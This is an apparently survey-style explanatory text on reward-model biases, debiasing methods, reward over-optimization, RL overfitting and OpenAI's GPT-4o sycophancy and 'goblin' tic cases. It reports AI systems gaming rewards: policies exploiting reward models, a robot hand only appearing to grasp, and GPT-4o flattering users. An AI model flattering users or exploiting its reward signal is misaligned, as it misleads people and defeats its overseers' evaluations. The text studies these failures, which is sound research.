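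Fein and colleagues tested reward models for length bias using school mathematics problems. For each problem, they produced a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. DeBERTa performed at chance with the shorter correct answer and much better with the padded one. Several newer models did worse with the padded one, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

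Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these newer models, shows why a single figure for length's share of the correlation would be misleading. Its rewards correlated positively with length (0.267) across a varied benchmark, but padding a correct mathematical answer lowered the answer's score. The share due to extra words would therefore be negative. An engineer who saw only the positive correlation and added a length penalty would worsen the model's actual bias against extra words.

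For DeBERTa, more of the correlation looks spurious. The researchers identified the direction in the model's internal states that separates padded answers from concise ones. Removing it reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. Across the five models, this correction lowered average accuracy on the benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. This is some evidence that the models did not need what the correction removed, but it may have removed a little real information, since longer explanations can be better.

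The two parts can also be separated statistically. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once all the other listed features are known. By this definition, length usually isn't spurious, because it carries information about thoroughness and other qualities missing from the list. Adding those qualities to the list might make length spurious. Applying the definition also requires knowing the true reward, which preference data alone cannot supply.

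### Methods for removing a bias

Every debiasing method needs an assumption to replace the information that the preference labels lack. Shen and colleagues assumed that length is easier to learn than quality. They trained a large reward model together with a small one and added random noise to the small model's input, so it could learn little except crude patterns. The two models jointly predicted people's preferences, which reduced the pressure in training on the large model to learn the crude patterns itself. The researchers then discarded the small model and used the large one for reinforcement learning. The risk is that the small model can also absorb signs of quality that are easy to learn.

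Wang and colleagues' method requires someone to name the feature. It sorts responses into groups, for instance by length, and adds a penalty to the training loss when the distribution of rewards differs between groups. The simpler version, which compares the groups as a whole, makes sense only if the feature is unrelated to quality. The planted phrase violated that assumption because it appeared mostly in preferred responses, so even a sound reward model would score responses with the phrase higher on average.

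The second version makes the comparison separately among preferred and among rejected responses. Within each set, responses received the phrase at random, so a sound reward should not differ between those with and without it. This is probably why the second version reduced the phrase's frequency to 19.78%, while the first reduced it only to 62.64%. However, on film reviews in which all the positive examples mentioned a particular topic, the second version reduced the bias but also cut accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from about 74% to 58%. Wang and colleagues also note that equal reward distributions are necessary but not sufficient for an unbiased reward.

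Fein and colleagues' correction works on a finished reward model. They average the model's internal states over answers with the feature and over answers without it, and take the difference as a direction *p*. From each new internal state *h* they then subtract its component along that direction:

$$h' \;=\; h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

where *p* has length 1 and α sets the strength, usually 1. The method assumes that the bias lies mainly along one direction and that little useful information shares it. This worked fairly well for length and hedging. For the confidence labels, a full-strength correction raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. For sycophancy it failed, because the researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

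Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when a method can provably find the legitimate part of the reward. They assume that hidden factors generate each text, some spurious and some not. If a researcher can measure a stand-in for the spurious factors, such as length, a model can in principle recover all the factors that are statistically independent of that stand-in. But the method also discards legitimate factors that are not independent of it, such as thoroughness if thorough answers tend to be longer.

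Ng and colleagues also prove a result for cases where the spurious feature is unknown, using differences between labellers. One labeller may like bullet points and another jokes, but all of them value correctness, so the factors they share are the legitimate ones. The proof assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of hidden factors, that every labeller responds to every legitimate factor, and that no spurious factor influences them all. If all labellers favour a confident tone, the method cannot distinguish confidence from a legitimate factor. This is a serious limit because the most important biases are likely to be common.

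Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, does not require anyone to name the feature either. It splits the model's representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only the first. A second network predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training alters that part to make the predictions fail. In the test with the planted phrase, CausalRM's accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the standard model.

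It is unclear why the method succeeded. The phrase predicted preferences very well in the training data, so the stated objective should have moved it from the second part into the first, where it could affect the reward. The method also limits how much information the first part can hold, which may have helped. An older method that uses only such a limit lost 4.0 points in the same test.

### When removing one bias increases another

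A debiased reward model can pass a test for the targeted bias and still train a worse policy. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this *reward bias substitution*, in which suppressing one unwanted feature shifts optimization onto others that correlate with it.

To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general requests, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each setting four times for 600 steps. Then they measured how the policy's answers had changed.

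| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the decline. The researchers' explanation is that hedges add words and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them.

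The experiment is better evidence of the harm than of the proposed explanation. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The policy may mainly have learned to answer too hastily, and shorter text also has less room for hedges, even if hedging doesn't affect the reward model's scores. Repeating the run with a reward model that had no bias against hedging would help separate these causes. According to Fein and colleagues, the reward model also already scored padding lower, so the penalty may have targeted a bias that was no longer there.

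A simplified model that Lamparth and colleagues use in a proof shows how such side effects arise. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and training also penalises drift from a reference policy with strength β. If these features follow a joint normal distribution in the reference policy's answers, removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature *j* by

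$$\Delta_j \;=\; -\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},\,j)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is the one in the reference policy's answers. Let β be 1. If longer answers are less confident, with a covariance of −0.5, average confidence rises by 0.5. If longer answers are also better, with a covariance of 0.3, average quality falls by 0.3.

"Moving pressure" is therefore a loose description of what happens in this model. The reward for confidence does not change, and confidence rises because the reward for length had been keeping it low. The paper's definition of substitution is also broader than the name suggests, since it counts any change in another unwanted feature when quality fails to improve. In the proof's example, the other unwanted feature becomes weaker.

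The formula also explains why a fixed set of test answers can miss the damage. The damage depends on covariances in the policy's own answers, which may differ from those in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that four reference policies can lead to four different outcomes, from clean success to substitution, with the same reward model, correction and test results. Even knowing the true reward for every test answer would not distinguish these outcomes. We can distinguish them by measuring quality and the other unwanted features in the answers of the policies trained before and after the correction.

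They found the same gap in a published method that plots reward against length and subtracts the trend. Across prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a benchmark of general requests. But reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before. Fein and colleagues' own correction did better, improving results with four of the five reward models in a test that sampled many answers and kept the highest-scoring one. The two papers share several authors, so a check by another group would be useful.

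Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though in two cases the drop appeared only in the researchers' own re-test. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the change in the policy's true quality. The survey therefore found little evidence that the corrections worked without substitution, but it provides little basis for estimating how often substitution occurs.

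Sycophancy could plausibly be such a side effect. In 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although it did not measurably increase sycophancy in the GRPO experiment. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers of trained policies, using two or more different reference policies. This check can still miss drift towards features that are not tracked.

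## Overfitting to feedback

A learner overfits when it adapts to chance features of a limited dataset and does worse on anything outside it. Limited feedback enters reinforcement learning at several points, so people use "overfitting" for four different failures. A reward model can memorize its training comparisons. Training can optimize a policy too far against a fixed reward model. A policy can fit the specific tasks it trains on, even when the scores are accurate. And a developer can give too much weight to one narrow kind of feedback.

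### Comparisons learned by heart

A reward model that predicts a rater's choice correctly may have learned a general rule, or it may only remember that comparison. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, told the two apart by training the same model with and without each comparison. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 overlapping subsets of the same data, arranged so that 20 subsets contained any given comparison and five did not. A comparison's memorization score is

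$$\text{CM} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \mid \text{seen}\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \mid \text{held out}\big]$$

If models trained on a comparison give the rater's choice a probability of 0.9, and models trained without it give 0.4, the score is the difference, 0.5, and the models had to memorize that choice. If the models trained without the comparison give 0.88 instead, the score is 0.02, and a general rule was enough to predict the choice.

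The researchers used two collections of human judgements. PRISM has about 58,000 comparisons of answers from 21 language models, and they used 137,000 comparisons from COMMUNITY, all of answers from a single model. They deliberately trained their models for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen comparisons was best after one. Memorization during the extra passes lowered this accuracy only slightly on average, from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. To find out which comparisons the models memorized, the researchers labelled the answers with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and trained another network to predict the scores from these features and from facts about the users and conversations.

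The models did better on training comparisons when the rater's preference was strong, but preference strength mattered much less on unseen comparisons. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a model should handle clear cases with a general rule and reserve memorization for close ones. The training loss may partly explain the pattern on PRISM, since it took preference strength into account. COMMUNITY has no ratings of preference strength, but the pattern also appeared there when the researchers estimated preference strength from other users' choices.

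The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the data had been collected. On PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to favour answers from certain language models and had to memorize the cases in which a less favoured model's answer won. On COMMUNITY, they did much worse on unseen comparisons from users with no more than secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

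For unseen pairs, the reward models relied heavily on length and on whether the answer complied with the request. When a rater had preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word, the models tended to memorize that comparison as an exception. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers that match none of these exceptions, so the reward model favors longer ones. High accuracy on the training comparisons can therefore hide the length bias that will shape the policy.

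These findings are associations, and the scores are noisy because each comparison has only five held-out models. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but these may not hold for reward models many times larger.

### Too much optimization against a fixed reward model

Even a reward model that memorizes nothing only estimates what people want, and a policy trained on it will find the answers that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case where a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly and the policy exploited this. The result is usually called *over-optimization*, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

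Measuring this with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on 90% of them. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws *n* answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To compare amounts of optimization, they measured how far the resulting policy π had moved from the initial policy π₀, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and its square root:

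$$\text{KL} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right], \qquad d \;=\; \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms. The gold score *R*, measured from the initial policy's average, fitted two curves:

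$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2β*d*, so it peaks where this is zero, at *d* = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The same calculation puts the peak for reinforcement learning at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling would give these results:

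| Answers sampled (*n*) | KL divergence | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Best-of-n sampling moves away from the initial policy so slowly that it loses less than a fifth of its peak gain even with a million samples. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000, which is good evidence for its shape in their setting.

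Larger proxies had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while training once on four times as many improved it substantially. This agrees with the earlier argument that repeated training on one set of judgements cannot remove the coincidences in them. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

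### Noise lowers the gain, and extrapolation reverses it

If a proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then an answer that scores *s* above average has an expected true quality of

$$s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

above average. With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points better. Half the apparent gain is luck, but a higher score still means a better answer, so noise of this kind never makes the gold curve turn down.

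Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after length stops helping. The spinning robot arm in the study by Tien and colleagues is an example of the same problem.

Performance also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits their results well. In that paper, correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance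 Sampling* (2025) found that, in experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, these methods did best after 30% to 40% of the training data and then got worse as KL divergence grew.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how their curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

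$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

When *K* is smaller, this gives the square-root rise at the start of the older curves. When log *M* is smaller, the comparisons no longer contain enough information to justify moving further. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence by this rule.

Their theory predicts a plateau, so something else must cause the decline. In their proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so its average score matches the true reward, and more optimization cannot lower the true reward. A decline therefore implies that the reward model generalizes incorrectly from the comparisons, for instance by extrapolating a preference for length.

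Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by labelling between 600 and 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. It fit clearly better than growth in proportion to *M* or to its square root, but for the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fit almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%). They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The curve may therefore reflect the value of varied prompts as much as the value of comparisons. They did not train policies on the proxies or use human judgements, and they name both as next steps.

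Two papers on robots question how researchers measure over-optimization. In *CriticHack* (2026), training raised the task success rate but also made one specific failure more common. A curve of average quality would not reveal this, because it shows only the net effect of the two changes. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a proof that a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, gives guarantees that KL divergence cannot. Chi-squared averages the probability ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm, so chi-squared increases much more when a policy starts to favor answers that used to be very rare. When best-of-n sampling goes from a thousand samples to a million, KL roughly doubles, while chi-squared grows about a thousandfold.

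### Memorized levels and irrelevant backgrounds

A policy that trains on too few tasks can overfit even if every score is correct. Researchers documented this in games and simulated robots around 2018. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) summarizes a maze study by Chiyuan Zhang and others, in which agents memorized their training situations and did poorly when they started from new positions in the same mazes. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes agents that trained on one level of a game based on Zelda. They scored close to the maximum on that level, but on other levels they often did worse than an agent that pressed buttons at random. Training on four levels instead of one helped only slightly.

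Agents may need many training levels to avoid overfitting. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels, and trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels for the same total time. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2018) found that agents generalized well once a simulator offered enough variety, but overfitted more when they observed natural data.

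*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines *observational overfitting* as an agent tying reward to features of what it sees that have no bearing on how the task works. For example, if each of ten training levels has its own wallpaper, an agent can memorize the levels by their wallpaper. It can learn to jump after two seconds when the wallpaper is blue, without ever looking at the gap in the floor. To study this, the researchers kept the underlying task fixed and changed only its appearance. Each version combined the useful features with decorative ones that varied from version to version, as *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. The researchers also proved that, for one simple linear task, gradient descent from a random start must leave a gap between training and test performance.

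In the wallpaper example, training correctly credits the jump, which earned the reward in that level, but ties the jump to the wallpaper instead of the gap. Training on more levels helps because the wallpaper then coincides less often with the right moment to jump.

Language models trained with verifiable rewards can show a similar gap. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that code meets its specification. Over about 13 passes through the training problems, the reward on unseen problems peaked at step 430, after which the model improved only on the training problems. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that the reasoning in a model's solutions to its training problems becomes so alike that an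 outsider can tell from the similarity which problems the model trained on.

### A single problem, sampled a million times

Training on one task can improve a language model's performance on others, although the game studies suggest it should be useless. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same result.

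Another problem that worked well is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could usually do everything except the final cube root. The answer in the key is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. The model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its first attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%, so the reward initially favoured a less accurate answer that the model rarely gave.

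Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but accuracy on other problems kept improving for well over a thousand more. The model could keep learning because each step used 1,024 rollouts. Even at 99% accuracy, about ten rollouts would fail per step, and each failure gives the other rollouts in its group a non-zero advantage.

After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts, the model did overfit. Its solutions to the sail problem turned into long multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its solutions to test problems stayed readable and accurate. When nearly every rollout succeeds, the reward does little to constrain the wording, and the training also included a small bonus for entropy, which favours varied output. Together these may explain the gibberish.

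The entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correctness, raised the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 for training on the best single problem. Much of the improvement therefore did not require the problem's answer. Wang and colleagues write that for some problems the gain may come mainly from correcting the answer format, and that this also explains a large part of the gain from the full set. Problems that the model almost never solved helped least, as one would expect if training needs occasional successes to reinforce.

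Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested how widely the result holds, using a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics and logic puzzles. They conclude that minimal training works mainly where the model is already strong, which they measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. The pattern also held on puzzles that showed no sign of contamination. On unfamiliar puzzles, training on a single example achieved little, whereas training on the full set with correct rewards raised the Qwen model's score from 1.5% to 42.6% on one collection. The game agents had started with no skill, so training on a single level had no existing ability to bring out.

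*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) suggests that the feedback limits single-problem training more than the problem does. It compares training a model on one problem using verifiable rewards with training it using a stronger model's guidance at every token. The guided model improved more than twice as much on new problems. The verifiable reward became less informative as the model learned to solve the problem, while the guidance could still correct differences between the learner and the stronger model.

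### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had noticed the problem by 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI published two explanations in 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,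 which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 0.3 points and raises its reward from users' ratings by 0.5. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the net effect is −0.21 + 0.15 = −0.06, and training discourages flattery. At 60%, the net effect is −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02, and training encourages it. If two changes each shifted five points of weight from the main reward to users' ratings, each would pass a test for flattery on its own, but the two combined would fail.

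These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account is tentative. The company called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. The two explanations also differ slightly, since the first describes thumbs-up data as an established part of training and the second as an addition in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose comments appear in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

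OpenAI's automated evaluations missed the problem because none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user response. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would be expected to do well. A larger trial would have produced the same result with greater statistical confidence. The testers' impressions were the only warning that did not depend on users' approval. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release.

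### When more data helps

Suppose two answers are equally useful but one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a reward model might learn a strong preference for flattery or almost none. With 10,000, the standard error falls to half a point, but the extra data doesn't correct the raters' bias, so the reward model learns their preference for flattery almost exactly.

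The experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues can show only the first of these effects, because they define the gold model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that a mismatch between people's labels and their real intentions is a separate source of over-optimization, which their study does not capture. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

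Some errors disappear only if the new data differ from the old. Thousands of extra CoinRun levels teach an agent to ignore the scenery, but not to look for a coin that is always at the far right, as in the earlier example. For a policy that has moved beyond its reward model's training data, developers can collect new comparisons of its current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this *k* times over a total distance *d* would raise the final gold score by

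$$\beta\, d \log k$$

if α and β stayed constant and the distances simply added up. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so retraining reduces the harm from extrapolation but not the loss that α reflects, such as the share of the gain that goes to noise.

None of this helps if the fresh judgements have the same bias as the old ones. More thumbs-up ratings would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of what users liked at that moment. To learn whether the advice had been good for them, OpenAI needed another kind of evidence, such as the judgement of its expert testers or the users' own opinions some weeks later.

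## When a rewarded habit spreads beyond its setting

A reward given in one setting can change behaviour in others, because the same parameters produce a model's answers to every prompt.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one verbal habit through several generations of models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

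Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. Still, a third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy personality.

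To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score outputs with creature words higher. This figure is a share of datasets, though some reports have taken it for a share of answers. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.

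The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it did not explain the other third of the mentions. OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without the prompt, and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. This would be expected if training had raised the words' raw scores by the same amount everywhere, because that multiplies a rare word's probability by about the same factor under any prompt. For example, the share of answers mentioning goblins might rise from 4% to 8% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. The model would then have learned to mention goblins more often, but not to limit this to the Nerdy prompt.

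OpenAI believes that later training spread the tic further. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. If some of those rollouts contain the tic, the model becomes more likely to produce it, and more of the next rollouts contain it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

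In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never included the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

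### Which step was the mistake?

The Nerdy reward was meant to favour playful answers, but it gave too much reward to one form of playfulness, the use of creature words. This was an error in the evaluator, so better credit assignment would not have helped, as with padding.

The tic spread to other prompts through over-broad learning, because the Nerdy reward never scored answers to those prompts. Choosing to reuse rollouts as training data was a separate mistake, because a model trained to imitate them copies a tic whether or not any reward favours it.

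The evidence for the evaluator's error is good but not conclusive. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. Scoring pairs of answers that are identical except that one says "goblin" and the other says "bug" would settle this. The evidence for the spread is the parallel rise with and without the prompt. OpenAI does not describe a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would show how much of the rise that reward caused. The reward's effect on the increase in GPT-5.5 can't be separated from the effect of the fine-tuning data either, since both were in place when its training began.

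Mentions of "goblin" in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, but this is weak evidence that the model itself changed. Two thirds of the mentions had come from that setting, so the total would have fallen even if the model's habits under every other prompt had stayed the same. The account also comes from OpenAI, which gave no absolute frequencies or data that outsiders could check.

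### Which of several rewarded features a model learns

If training rewarded goblins only under the Nerdy prompt and didn't discourage them elsewhere, then the rule "mention goblins when the prompt is Nerdy" fit the training as well as the rule "always mention goblins." The earlier example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent runs right instead of seeking the coin, involves the same kind of ambiguity. It comes from an experiment with the game CoinRun that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. Running right and seeking the coin both earned full reward on every training level, so the reward alone can't explain why the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

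*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested one explanation, that a model learns whichever feature it can detect more easily. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the model earned reward for positive text if the rating was above six and for negative text otherwise. In the basic version, the word "review" followed every high rating and no low one, so the model could rely on either the number or the word. They then tested it on prompts where the two conflicted.

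Researchers measured how easily the model could detect each feature by training a classifier to recognise it and counting the bits needed to transmit the correct labels. The faster the classifier learns a feature, the fewer bits its labels need. Across several tasks, the easier the intended feature was to detect relative to the spurious one, the more reward the policy earned on prompts where the two features disagreed.

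Training on counterexamples also helped, but some tasks needed far more of them than others. These were prompts that contained the spurious feature without the intended one. For the policy to score well on such prompts, they had to make up 1% of the training prompts in the task with the easiest of three intended features, 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that depended on counting spaces.

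The model did not always learn the right feature when it learned to ignore the wrong one. With 50% counterexamples, only a quarter of the training prompts in the counting task contained the intended feature. The model then did badly even on prompts with both features, perhaps because it had learned to always write negative text. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, and they tested only one pair of features at a time.

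*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) examines the same question for three other training methods, using weak and strong spurious correlations deliberately added to tasks in mathematics, instruction following and answering questions about documents.

The model may also have come to mention goblins everywhere because limiting the habit to Nerdy conversations would have required it to detect the Nerdy personality. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

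### Flawless labels and unlimited data

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that more data can fail to correct reliance on spurious features, even when those features sometimes disagree with the intended ones, the labels are correct and the comparisons are unlimited. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the direct alignment methods mentioned earlier.

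Their argument rests on several premises. The policy scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Some of these are causal, meaning that they determine how good the answer is, and the rest are spurious. Changing only the spurious features would not change anyone's preference. Training also stays in a "local regime", where the score differences remain small enough for a linear approximation. The weights θ̃, measured from those of the original policy, then settle where

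$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta \;=\; \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here μ is the average difference in features between the preferred and the rejected answer, Σ is the average of the products of those differences, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point. The equation gives the weights that come closest to scoring every preferred answer above its rejected one by the same amount, however much better it is.

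A small example shows how a spurious feature can get weight even when every label is correct. Suppose the preferred answer is better by 1 point of quality in half the comparisons and by 3 points in the other half. It is also more formal by 1 point in 80% of comparisons and less formal by 1 point in the rest, regardless of the difference in quality. In units of 2/β, quality gets a weight of 0.36 and formality gets 0.17. Formality gets weight because it usually favours the preferred answer, so including it brings the leads closer to the common target. If an answer were better than its rival by 1 point but less formal by 3, the policy would then rank it below the rival. More comparisons from the same source would only make the estimates of these two weights more precise.

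Moya and colleagues identify two ways a spurious feature can gain weight. It can be more common in preferred answers, as formality is here, or it can correlate with a causal feature and receive some of that feature's weight. They conclude that the spurious feature's weight is generically nonzero, which allows for exceptions where the two effects cancel.

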